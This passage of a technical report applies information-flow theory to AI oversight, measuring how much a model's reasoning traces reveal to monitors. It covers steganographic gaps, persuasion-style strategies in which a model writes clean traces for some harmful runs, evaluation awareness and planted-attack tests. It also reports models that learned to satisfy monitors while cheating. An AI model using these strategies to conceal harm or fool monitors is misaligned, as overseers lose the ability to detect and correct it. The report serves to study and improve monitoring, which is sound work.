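The amount lost does depend on the stakes. If a summariser left out half of the warning signs at random, the signs would appear in 45% of harmful runs and 3.5% of harmless ones. For the overseer who loses 10,000 from a miss and 100 from a false alarm, the expected loss would rise from 14.9 to 47.5 per run. An overseer who intervened in every run anyway would lose nothing extra.

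The result doesn't apply to a summariser with another source of information. A summariser that can also read server logs might add a fact that the trace omits. If the monitored model writes the summary, it may also draw on information about why it acted, and so could reveal something that the trace conceals. The model's final answer could do the same, because the model writes it with the prompt still in view. An overseer can guard against losing information by asking for the trace as well as the summary or answer, since the overseer can always ignore one of them.

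Capacity is useful for judging very short summaries. Alvim and colleagues prove that two consecutive processing steps together cannot have a greater capacity than either step alone. A monitor that reports only "flag" or "no flag" has a capacity of at most 1 bit, so its report can at most double any non-negative expected gain, however informative the trace was. This is another reason for monitors to report probabilities or quote the relevant passages.

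The ordering will rarely rank two separately trained models, because each usually reveals something that the other doesn't. The overseer then has to go back to comparing them across a range of stakes.

### The most revealing transcript and the worst one

Capacities average over traces, so they can hide large differences between individual transcripts. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure the leakage from a single outcome. For a trace z, pointwise maximal leakage is

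log2 of the largest P(s | z) / P(s) over all possible hidden states s.

Pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a single trace could raise the expected gain of any reader with non-negative gains. The average of the factors themselves over all traces is the sum of the column maxima. In the key example, a mention has a factor of 3.33 and occurs in 12% of runs, while no mention has a factor of 1.08 and occurs in 88%, so the average is 1.35.

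Saeidian and colleagues compare two channels, each with three equally likely secrets and a maximal leakage of 1 bit. In the first channel, every output has a factor of 2. In the second, the factors are 2, 1.5 and 3, and the output with a factor of 3, which occurs one time in six, reveals the secret completely. A hospital might find that output unacceptable, but an overseer would welcome it.

A related limit applies to the most revealing trace. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* gives the capacity for a reader judged by the most favourable output as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two entries in the same column. For the warning-sign traces, that ratio is 0.90/0.07, or 12.9, and no trace can multiply the odds of harm by more than that. An overseer who initially puts the probability of harm at one in a million and acts at about 1% would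 need a factor of 10,000, so these traces could never change that overseer's action.

The worst transcript for a defender of secrets is the most revealing one, but an overseer needs a different criterion. If the stakes are agreed, a natural candidate is the trace that leaves the largest expected loss after the overseer's best response. With losses of 10,000 and 100, that is a trace with a warning sign, after which the overseer intervenes and expects to lose 91 because most warnings are false. The expected loss after a trace without a warning is only 8.7.

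But the worst actual outcome is a harmful run with no warning, where the overseer does nothing and loses 10,000. To find such cases without agreed stakes, ask how far a trace moves the overseer away from the truth. If s is the true state, the factor by which the trace reduces its probability is

P(s) / P(s | z) = P(z) / P(z | s).

This is largest when the trace is common overall but rare when s is true. The worst transcript for the overseer is therefore a harmful run whose trace looks like one from an ordinary harmless run.

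Pointwise maximal leakage is only 0.01 bits for the trace without a warning, which raises the probability of "harmless" from 99.2% to 99.9%. But the trace also reduces the probability of harm from 0.8% to 0.09%, a factor of 9.2. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that detects such reductions, called pointwise maximal cost. It is the logarithm of the largest P(s) / P(s | z) over all hidden states s. The motivation is a cautious adversary who wants to avoid errors. For the trace without a warning, pointwise maximal cost is 3.2 bits.

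The same formula limits how often a trace can be this misleading. To average the factor P(z) / P(z | s) over the traces that occur when s is true, we weight each trace by P(z | s). This cancels the denominator, and the remaining terms P(z) add up to at most 1. So among runs where s is true, at most one in k can have a trace that reduces the probability of s by a factor of k or more. In the example, 10% of harmful runs have a trace that reduces the probability by a factor of 9.2, close to the maximum of 11%.

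This limit holds for any prior and any stakes, but only if the overseer's channel table is correct. Pointwise maximal cost becomes infinite if the table gives a trace zero probability in a harmful state. An overseer who trusts that zero will rule out harm after seeing the trace, so no loss, however large, would justify intervening. If the zero only means that no harmful run in the sample produced such a trace, a small positive probability would be safer.

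## Assumptions the three measures share: a perfect reader and an indifferent writer

Mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage all assume a reader who knows how common each hidden state is and how often each state produces each trace, and who can use everything the text contains. They also assume that the writer's habits don't change once measurement starts. Real overseers estimate the probabilities from limited tests and can misread a trace. Developers may also have trained the model on the overseers' verdicts.

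Li and colleagues describe oversight as a chain from the model's computation to its trace, and from the trace to a monitor, with separate limits at each link. A leakage figure calculated from a channel table measures only the first link, on the assumption that the monitor reads the trace perfectly.

### When the reader's beliefs are wrong

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, consider a password that is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told an attacker that it is A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The attacker tries A and the system rejects it. The attacker now thinks B and C are equally likely, so the entropy of the attacker's beliefs has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit. A measure of uncertainty would show no leak, although the attacker has discarded a false belief.

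They therefore measure how much closer the reader gets to the truth. If s is the true state and b gives the reader's beliefs, the information gained from output z is

log2(b(s | z) / b(s)).

If the password is C, the attacker gains log2(0.50 / 0.01), or 5.64 bits. If it is A, a successful login provides only 0.03 bits. The measure is negative when an output moves the reader away from the truth, which Clarkson and colleagues call misinformation. If the reader's beliefs are correct, the average of the measure is the mutual information.

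A large gain can mean that the reader started with an inaccurate prior. In the leaked key example, suppose the overseer thinks the model uses the key in 2% of runs, when the true figure is 20%. The traces then provide 0.147 bits on average, compared with 0.106 for an overseer with the right prior, but the remaining logarithmic loss is also higher, at 1.005 points instead of 0.616. The mistaken overseer also makes worse decisions. A mention of the key raises their estimate only to 14%, so they pass every run and lose 2.4 hours per run, compared with 1.64 for the overseer with the right prior.

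Reading traces can even do harm if the overseer is wrong about the channel. Suppose the overseer has the right prior but relies on tests of an older model, whose traces mentioned the key in 95% of the runs that used it, while the current model's traces do so in 40%. After reading a trace with no mention, the overseer puts the probability of key use at 1.3%, but it is actually 14%. If repairs take 40 hours, the overseer passes those runs and loses an average of 5 hours per run across all runs. Escalating every run without reading any traces would have lost 2 hours per run. The guarantee that leakage is never negative holds only for a reader with the right table.

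*Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* (Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, 2010) made a similar correction to Bayes vulnerability. The reader picks the guess that seems most probable, but the score is the true probability that this guess is right. In the paper's example, a secret number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the reader fully trusts a tip about whether it is odd or even. One program reveals whether the number is in the lower or upper half. Another identifies 0 and 3 exactly but gives the same output for 1 and 2. The table applies the paper's definition to tips of different reliability.

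| How often the tip is right | Correct guesses from the tip alone | With the first program | With the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 51% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A reader with no tip would be right 25% of the time, so a bad tip is worse than none. The first program doubles the reader's chance of being right in each of the first two rows, so its min-entropy leakage is 1 bit in both, even though one reader ends up almost always right and the other almost always wrong. The second program is much more useful to a misinformed reader because its output can contradict the tip, and the reader then discards the tip.

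An overseer could use server logs from a random sample of runs for the same purpose. Reporting the final success rate alongside the leakage would also help, since leakage alone doesn't show that the reader is misinformed. Hamadou and colleagues bound the effect of mistaken beliefs by how bad the reader's guesses are. If the chosen guess is always at least half as likely to be right as the best one, mistaken beliefs raise the remaining min-entropy by at most 1 bit.

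### Information that a limited reader can use

An encrypted message may carry complete information about an enemy's plans and still be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that information should depend on what the reader can compute. They start with a family V of prediction methods available to the reader, such as all linear models. In this report's notation, usable information is

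I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z),

where H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any method in V can achieve with the trace, and H_V(S) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the trace, so usable information is never negative. Practical monitors don't always meet this condition, and one that doesn't might do better without the trace. Anwar and colleagues, who derived the square-root bound on uplift, cite cases where misleading rationalizations distracted monitors and instructions planted in the text hijacked them.

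In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) allow any utility function in place of the logarithmic loss. They define usable information as the best expected utility that methods in V can achieve with the trace, minus the best they can achieve without it.

With no limit on the reader, this is additive g-leakage. To see why, let a method d assign an action d(z) to each trace z, and let the gain function g be the utility. The expected gain is

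Σ_z Σ_s P(s) × P(z | s) × g(d(z), s).

If every method is available, the reader can choose the best action for each trace without affecting the choice for any other. The maximum therefore moves inside the sum over traces:

Σ_z max_w Σ_s P(s) × P(z | s) × g(w, s) = V_g(S|Z).

Without the trace, the reader must choose one action for all runs, which gives V_g(S). Additive g-leakage is the value with the trace minus V_g(S). If the method must also take the prompt into account, the same argument applies to each prompt separately. A limited reader must choose the same action for traces it can't tell apart.

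Suppose some traces in the key example contain a subtle sign of key use, such as a correct answer after a failed derivation. An expert notices this sign, but an ordinary reader sees only whether the trace mentions the key. The hours lost are the same as in the original example, with 12 for repairs.

| Kind of trace | Runs | Runs that used the key | Expert's action | Ordinary reader's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
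| Mentions the key | 120 | 80 | Block | Block |
| No mention, but a subtle sign | 128 | 90 | Block | Pass |
| Neither | 752 | 30 | Pass | Pass |

The expert loses 0.75 hours per run and the ordinary reader loses 1.64. Without traces, both would lose 2, so the usable information is 1.25 hours for the expert and 0.36 for the ordinary reader. A better monitor could recover only 0.89 of the ordinary reader's 1.64 lost hours, which are lost because this reader can't use some of the evidence in the text. The other 0.75 are lost because the text lacks the evidence.

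### Readers who can and cannot decode a trace

Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. Traditional detection methods compare the text with innocent examples, but nobody has a collection of model traces known to be innocent. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues therefore compare a reader that can decode the hidden content with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The decoding gap, which they call the steganographic gap, is the usable information the first reader gets from a text minus what the second gets from it. Dividing the gap by the first reader's usable information gives the share that only the first reader can use.

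For a reasoning trace, the first reader is the model that wrote it and the second is another model. The researchers give both models the trace, ask them to answer a question without further reasoning, and compare how much each improves. Anthropic's published test instead checks whether a model does worse with a paraphrase of its own trace. A drop could mean that the paraphrase removed a hidden message or that it damaged useful reasoning.

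Because the models they tested had only early steganographic abilities, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning in several ways. The gap behaved largely as expected:

- In one task, the second reader missed 92% of the usable information when it knew nothing of the writer's conventions and 29% when it knew some of them. The gap was close to zero when the two readers were identical.
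- The gap grew as the researchers obscured more of the text, and as they gave the writer more training in obscuring it.
- It shrank when the second reader had more time to reason about the trace.

Stronger monitors did not always have smaller gaps. When the writer was a version of GPT-4.1, monitors based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because text from a related model is easier to interpret. The gap can also be negative, as it was for a small model that started from a lower baseline and gained more from readable traces than the writer did.

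The gap depends on what the overseer wants to know. In one test, the same obscured traces had almost no gap for predicting the model's answer but a large gap for detecting remarks that the model knew it was being evaluated. A developer who checked only how well the answer could be predicted would have missed the large gap.

The decoding gap is useful for finding private codes, but it can't detect a fact that the writer leaves out, so a gap of zero is not evidence of full disclosure. In another experiment, a model learned to write summaries of loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision in the biased training data. Both readers could predict the decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy, but neither could extract usable information about nationality. The gap for nationality was therefore zero, even though the summaries concealed the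 reason for the decision from both readers.

The comparison also requires each reader to do its best. The gap looks too large if a poor prompt makes the trusted model underperform, and too small if the writer deliberately does badly when reading its own trace. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is worse for models that recognise when someone is testing them.

### Misreading the trace and misjudging the behaviour

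A monitor can fail because it doesn't predict what the model is about to do, or because it predicts the action but doesn't classify it as misconduct. Anwar and colleagues call the first the information gap and the second the elicitation error. For example, a monitor might not predict from a trace that the model will hard-code the answers to its tests, or it might predict the hard-coding but classify it as acceptable.

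They model a practical monitor as working in two steps: predicting the output from the prompt and trace, then judging whether that output has the property of interest. The information gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's true output probabilities and the monitor's predictions. The elicitation error is the corresponding divergence for the judgment. The monitor's accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most

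√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

If the two errors add up to 0.02 nats, the monitor is within 20 percentage points of the ideal. This limit is loose, like the bound on uplift, but separating the two errors helps in deciding what to fix. Adapting the monitor to samples of the model's traces and outputs can reduce the information gap. A larger monitor, more computing time or a better way of asking the question can reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have limited ability to write in code.

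Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the copy predicts outputs exactly as the original does. The elicitation error remains, and a copy that shares the original's aims might judge the original leniently. Like the rest of that framework, the split between information gap and elicitation error doesn't directly cover hidden causes such as use of a leaked key.

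### Why a summary can help a limited reader

A summary made only from the trace can't help a perfect reader, by the further-processing theorem, but it can help a limited one. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a transformation creates no new information but can make existing information more usable, as decryption does.

In the key example, suppose a summariser flags every trace that contains the subtle sign. The ordinary reader can then act like the expert, and the value of reading rises from 0.36 to 1.25 hours per run. The expert gains nothing from the flag, because it depends only on the trace.

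Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite traces, rewarding it for reducing the decoding gap and penalising it if the writer's answer changed. The rewritten traces nearly eliminated the gap, mostly because the trusted reader could use more of the text. A rewriter trained without the gap in its reward helped the trusted reader much less.

A summary may still leave a limited reader worse off. Someone has to decide what the summariser should preserve, and a summariser trained on one question may delete evidence about another. Keeping the original trace available protects against this only if someone is able and willing to go back to it.

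### When the writer chooses the channel

So far we have treated the channel as fixed, and the overseer's task as discovering what it is. But rewards during training change a model's traces, and a strategic model might choose what to reveal. Economists who study persuasion model a writer, called the sender, who chooses the channel to influence what the reader does.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants. It therefore points to guilt in 60% of cases, half of them wrongly. The judge, who is exactly undecided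 in those cases, convicts. (The model assumes that an undecided reader does what the sender wants.)

The judge understands all of this and is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone. The investigation therefore has zero min-entropy leakage, although it provides 0.28 bits of mutual information.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer who loses 10,000 from a missed harmful run and 100 from a needless intervention. Suppose 5% of runs are harmful. By default, the overseer intervenes in every run and loses an average of 95 per run. A model can minimize interventions by writing clean traces for all harmless runs and 19% of harmful ones, and admitting the harm in the rest. The probability of harm after a clean trace is then 0.99%, which is just low enough for the overseer to let the run continue.

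These traces reveal 81% of the harm. The concealed share is 27% by mutual information and 19% by min-entropy leakage. But the overseer still loses 95 on each harmful run it misses, so the concealed share is 100% by g-leakage. The model revealed a lot, but only where doing so made its clean traces more convincing.

The overseer also has no margin for error. If harm occurs in 10% of runs but the overseer still assumes 5%, the same policy loses 190 per run, while intervening every time would lose 90. The overseer's mistaken beliefs are therefore more dangerous when the writer has adapted to them.

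In this setup, the overseer could do better by announcing a stricter rule and sticking to it. If the overseer lets a run continue only when the chance of harm is at most 0.1%, the model's best response is to write clean traces for only about 2% of harmful runs, and the overseer's loss falls to about 9.5 per run. This works only if the model can adapt and the overseer will intervene whenever a trace doesn't meet the rule, even when that seems wasteful.

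### Persuasion without a promise

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't change or suppress a result after seeing it, and that the reader knows the channel. A fixed model roughly satisfies these assumptions if it behaves the same way in tests and in use, because developers can then measure its channel. The assumptions fail for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Dropping the assumption may not protect the overseer. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can repeat an experiment in private and disclose only a favourable result can, under certain conditions, do as well as one bound by a promise. A comparable risk would arise if a model or developer could generate several traces and choose which one the overseer sees.

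The writer doesn't need a motive for any of this. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human feedback turns a model's statements about following instructions into a persuasive signal, because the training rewards text that people find convincing. This interpretation of training doesn't establish that models reach the sender's ideal strategy, but the experiments in which models learned to satisfy a monitor while continuing to cheat suggest that training can move traces toward it.

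*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much a reader can still gain from such a sender. An AI sees a string of bits, and a person tries to guess each bit correctly. The AI wants the person to guess 1 as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI uses a strategy that is best for itself, the person scores at most 1.5 times what they would using only the prior. In one six-bit example the ratio reaches 39/31, or about 1.26. When the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, just as the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor. The bound limits how much a misaligned sender can help even a reader who makes no mistakes.

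### What each measure leaves cheapest to omit

A developer who rewards models for high leakage, or chooses between models by their scores, in effect penalizes each omission by the amount it lowers the score. A writer under this pressure can keep most of its score by omitting whatever lowers it least. A measurement taken before the pressure began then understates the risk, because the writer shifts its omissions to information that the score barely covers.

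In the earlier case of warning signs, harm occurs in 1 run in 125, and the signs appear in 90% of harmful runs and 7% of harmless ones. Suppose the traces also reveal which of two equally likely templates the model used, and the writer then removes all the warning signs.

| Measure | Score with warning signs | Score without them | Cheapest things to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.0235 bits | 1 bit | Rare facts, however harmful |
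| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 1 bit | Evidence too weak to change the best guess |
| Additive g-leakage | 65.1 units of loss avoided | 0 | Harms missing from the gain table, and evidence that wouldn't change the action |

Mutual information falls by about 2%, and the writer could make up that loss by describing something harmless in slightly more detail. Min-entropy leakage doesn't fall at all. G-leakage falls to zero, but only because the analyst listed this harm and gave it the right stakes. If the analyst had overlooked the harm, hiding it would not have lowered g-leakage either.

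Reporting several measures makes this harder to exploit, though not impossible. In *Leakage-Minimal Design*, Khouzani and Malacaria discuss systems that must produce distinguishable outputs while revealing as little as possible. Under some highly symmetrical constraints, one design leaks least by every measure. In work on deterministic channels, Khouzani and Malacaria found that the best design depends on the measure. A writer could therefore sometimes have to do worse on one measure to satisfy another, but an overseer shouldn't count on this.

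A writer can also conceal information by switching between habits. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) imagine one oracle who always tells the truth and another who always lies. A questioner who knows which oracle is answering can learn the truth from either, but learns nothing if a hidden coin toss decides who answers. More generally, when a writer hides its choice between channels, the resulting mixture never leaks more than the leakiest channel by any of the three measures. By mutual information and additive g-leakage, it also never leaks more than the channels' average, weighted by how often the writer uses each one. A developer who tests each version of a model separately, then deploys a mixture without telling the overseer which version wrote which trace, could therefore overstate what the overseer will learn.

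Alvim and colleagues treat this as a game in which the reader also has choices. When the writer can adapt to the reader's method, the reader does better by being unpredictable. An overseer could therefore choose at random which runs to check against server logs and which questions to ask about them, so that the model can't learn which omissions will go undetected.

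## Estimating concealment from transcripts

The calculations so far assume a known channel table. A developer measuring a real model has only transcripts of traces and the outputs that followed, with a reliable label for the hidden state in some of the runs.

Counting how often each trace occurs under each hidden state doesn't work, because long traces almost never repeat. If 1,000 runs produce 1,000 different traces, each trace appears with exactly one hidden state. Going by the counts, reading a trace would then always reveal the state, even if the traces were random text.

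### What a working monitor proves

Each of the three measures is defined for the best possible reader, so no actual monitor can do better than that reader on average. A monitor's average result is therefore a lower bound on what the traces disclose and an upper bound on what they conceal.

| Measure | What the monitor produces | Lower bound on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | A probability for each hidden state | H(S) minus the average logarithmic loss |
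| Min-entropy leakage | One guess | log2(accuracy / V(S)) |
| Additive g-leakage | An action | Average gain minus V_g(S) |

In the leaked key example, suppose a monitor forecasts a 60% chance of key use after a mention and 15% otherwise, when the correct figures are 67% and 14%. Its average loss is 0.618 points, so the traces must carry at least 0.103 bits, close to the true figure of 0.106.

The test must use fresh transcripts, because results on transcripts used to train or choose the monitor overstate its performance. With the logarithmic score, forecasts must also stay away from 0 and 1, because one confident error can otherwise dominate the average.

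A poor result proves much less, because the monitor may have missed evidence that is in the text. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Mistral Small 3.2 to be more open and had three monitors read the same traces from it. The traces scored 57, 64 or 76 out of 100, depending on the monitor. A developer should probably try several monitors, choose the best on one set of transcripts, and report its result on another.

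The guarantee does not cover uplift, the gain in accuracy from adding the trace to the prompt. If the monitor that sees only the prompt performs badly, the measured uplift can exceed the true uplift. The concealed remainder avoids this problem because the value of full knowledge depends only on the prior and the stakes.

### Ceilings on estimates of mutual information

Some estimates of mutual information have a built-in maximum. The mutual-information reward of Anwar and colleagues compares the probability of an output after its own trace with its average probability after a group of 16 traces:

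log2( P(o | x, z) / average of P(o | x, z_k) over the 16 traces ).

The output's own trace is one of the 16, so the average is at least a sixteenth of the numerator. The ratio therefore can't exceed 16, and the estimate can't exceed 4 bits. With K traces, the maximum is log2 K bits. A trace that determined every character of a long program could carry hundreds of bits, but the estimate would still be 4 bits.

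Better statistics can't remove the problem entirely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that if a method gives a valid lower bound on mutual information with high confidence, whatever the underlying distribution, that bound can't grow faster than in proportion to log N, where N is the number of samples. Doubling the largest amount a developer can certify therefore means roughly squaring the number of transcripts. The reason is similar to the problem with counting. If no value repeats in a sample, the data look much the same whether there are many possible values or vastly more.

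Both ceilings matter for estimates about whole outputs or secrets with many values. To certify all 13.3 bits of a random four-digit PIN, for example, a contrastive estimate would need groups of at least 10,000. Neither ceiling matters much for a yes/no hidden state, which has at most 1 bit of entropy.

### Learning g-leakage from examples

*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli et al., 2020) shows how to estimate posterior g-vulnerability without estimating the channel table. The method turns the search for the best action into an ordinary classification problem by copying each labelled transcript in proportion to the gains.

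In the example where the overseer can pass, escalate or block a run, the copies look like this:

| Run | Copies labelled "pass" | Copies labelled "escalate" | Copies labelled "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the key | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Did not use the key | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The 120 traces that mention the key produce 480 copies labelled "pass", 1,200 labelled "escalate" and 1,240 labelled "block". A classifier that predicts the most common label predicts "block" for these traces, which is also the best action. For the other 880 traces, the most common label is "pass", with 9,120 copies. The counts of the most common label in each group add up to 10,360, or 10.36 per run, which is the g-vulnerability calculated earlier.

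Romanelli and colleagues tested the method with nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks, and it beat counting when there were many possible outputs. They also proved that suitable classifiers approach the right answer with enough data. The amount of data needed depends on the channel, so the result on fresh transcripts is only a lower bound.

Later work has made the task easier in two ways. First, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bayes Security* that observing an output reduces a single guesser's error by the largest proportion when two secrets are equally likely and all others are impossible. An analyst who wants that worst case for secrecy therefore needs to compare only pairs of secrets. Second, a language model can now read the traces without special training. The decoding-gap experiments in the previous section used such a model, so they in effect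 estimated g-leakage for a limited reader.

### Planting a rare state

A hidden state that occurs in one run in 1,000 may not appear in the transcripts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 runs. That many runs would probably provide only a handful of cases, far too few to estimate how often a monitor misses them. Collecting 100 cases would take about 100,000 transcripts, and someone would have to label the transcripts by a method that doesn't rely on the traces.

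Alternatively, researchers can plant the state by creating some runs with it and some without it. They estimate the two rows of the channel table separately, then insert the prior and the stakes. They can recalculate the result for any other prior or stakes without new runs.

Suppose researchers plant an attacker's instruction in 200 runs and leave 200 clean. A monitor flags 180 of the planted runs (90%) and 14 of the clean ones (7%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 85% to 93% for the first rate and 4% to 11% for the second. As before, the overseer loses 10,000 from a missed attack and 100 from a needless intervention. The expected loss for an overseer who intervenes after every flag is

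p × (share of attacks missed) × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (false alarm rate) × 100,

where p is the probability of an attack. The error bars in the table take p as given.

| Planted runs | Clean runs | Probability of attack | Expected loss per run | Concealed share, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.8% | 14.9 ± 4.8 | 13% to 25% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.1% | 8.0 ± 3.6 | 44% to 100% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.0 ± 0.7 | 73% to 86% |

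A state with a probability of 0.8% would appear in about three of 400 natural runs, so planting it makes much better use of the same number of runs.

When attacks are very rare, nearly all the statistical error comes from the clean runs. The overseer sees so many of them that a small error in the false alarm rate outweighs a larger error in the detection rate. Clean runs are also easier to collect, so a developer can usually gather thousands of them.

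Planting attacks can't reduce the uncertainty in the prior p, the rate of attacks in natural runs. If 3,000 natural runs contain no attacks, the rate could still plausibly be anything up to about one in 1,000, so the developer should report the concealed share for several values of p. The error bars also assume independent runs, but test suites usually run each question many times. A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for this by resampling questions as well as runs.

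### Do planted states resemble natural ones?

Runs with a planted state are useful only if the model writes about that state as it would about a natural one. A model can easily mention a hint in its prompt, but may not as easily mention a goal it acquired in training. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests.

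Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes this ability as a threat to the evaluations behind developers' safety frameworks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

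A model's suspicion that it is being tested is itself a hidden state, and these percentages cover only the suspicions that models stated. The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model suspected tests less often or that it mentioned its suspicions less often.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the monitor catches 90% of planted attacks, and the model suspects a test in 43% of the planted runs and always reveals the attack in those runs. The monitor would then catch only 82% of attacks when the model doesn't suspect a test. With attacks in 0.8% of runs, the expected loss would rise from 14.9 to 21.0. If the model suspected a test in 90% of the planted runs, the 90% overall detection rate would be compatible with the monitor catching no attacks in the rest.

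Natural cases can provide a check on planted ones if the developer found them through sources other than the trace, such as server logs or damage reports, and those sources don't over-represent the kinds of attack that traces reveal. Cases found by reading the trace can't show how often traces hide the state. A detection rate far lower on natural cases than on planted ones would be a reason to distrust the planted estimate, even with only a few dozen natural cases.

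### The product of sensitivity and specificity

Published monitorability scores usually combine two rates. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs that it doesn't flag. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposed multiplying them and called the product g-mean². *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for it, and OpenAI reports the results for its own models.

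Both rates come from the rows of the channel table, so the score doesn't change with how common misbehaviour is. In *CoT monitorability*, yongzx (2026) argues for the score on this ground. F1, a popular alternative, combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how often a model misbehaves as well as how easy it is to monitor. For warning signs that appear in 90% of harmful runs and 7% of harmless ones, F1 is 0.91 if half the runs are harmful and 0.17 if one in 125 is, while the product is 0.84 in both cases.

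Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, doesn't change with the prior either. It is one minus the balanced error rate described earlier, and also the expected gain under the gain function that cancels the prior. For the leaked key, sensitivity is 0.40 and specificity is 0.95, so balanced accuracy is 0.675. Doubling it gives 1.35, the same factor as the min-capacity.

The product of sensitivity and specificity is not an expected gain under any gain function. If an overseer tosses a fair coin to decide which of two monitors to follow, the expected gain must be the average of the two monitors' expected gains. A monitor that flags every run has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and a monitor that flags nothing has the reverse, so the product is 0 for both. Tossing a coin to choose between them makes both rates 0.5 and the product 0.25, but the average of the two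 products is 0.

A coin flip scores 0.25 without using any information from the trace. A monitor that catches 20% of harmful runs and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20, although every run it flags is harmful. Balanced accuracy ranks the two more sensibly, giving the coin flip 0.50 and the monitor 0.60.

The product still implies stakes for small changes. If sensitivity rises by a and specificity by b, the product rises by about specificity × a + sensitivity × b. Matching this to an expected loss gives

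loss from a miss / loss from a false alarm = ((1 − p) / p) × (specificity / sensitivity).

| Score | Implied ratio of losses if 1 run in 125 is harmful |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 124 |
| Product, for the warning signs (90% and 93%) | 128 |
| Product, for the open admissions (50% and 100%) | 248 |
| Sensitivity alone | Infinite |

The overseer in the examples had a ratio of 100, so balanced accuracy and the product of sensitivity and specificity happen to suit that overseer fairly well. But the stakes implied by the product depend on the monitor under test, and the stakes implied by every score except accuracy and sensitivity alone also depend on how rare harm is. Two monitors with the same product can leave this overseer with different losses. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity and one with 64% sensitivity and 100% specificity both score 0.64, but the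 overseer loses 35.8 per run with the first and 28.8 with the second.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked the product of sensitivity and specificity for two small models during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's highest average was 0.542 when its training data contained no instruction-following tasks, and 0.639 when a final stage of such tasks was added. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, each would be about 74% in the first case and 80% in the second. Both averages are peaks over many checkpoints, so chance probably inflates them a little.

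### When the hint may not have mattered

A model that gives the answer suggested by a planted hint might have given it anyway, so researchers don't know in which runs the hint caused the answer.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 30% of runs without a hint and 60% of runs with one. Among the hinted runs that give this answer, the hint must be responsible for at least R = (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. Suppose also that the monitor reports the hint's influence in 40% of those same runs. OpenAI's score for the monitor's sensitivity is the 40% divided by R, with a maximum of 1, which comes to 80%.

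Fu and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound on causal recall, the share of answers caused by the hint that the monitor detects. The monitor flagged 24 of the 60 answers. All 24 could be among the 30 that the hint caused, which gives 80%. They could equally all be among the other 30, which gives zero. If F is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, causal recall lies between

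(F + R − 1) / R and F / R,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Fu and colleagues note that an OpenAI research note of 20 October 2026 derived equivalent bounds.

| Answer rate without the hint | With the hint | Minimum share due to the hint (R) | Causal recall if the monitor flags 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 60% | 83% | 28% to 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 0% to 80% |

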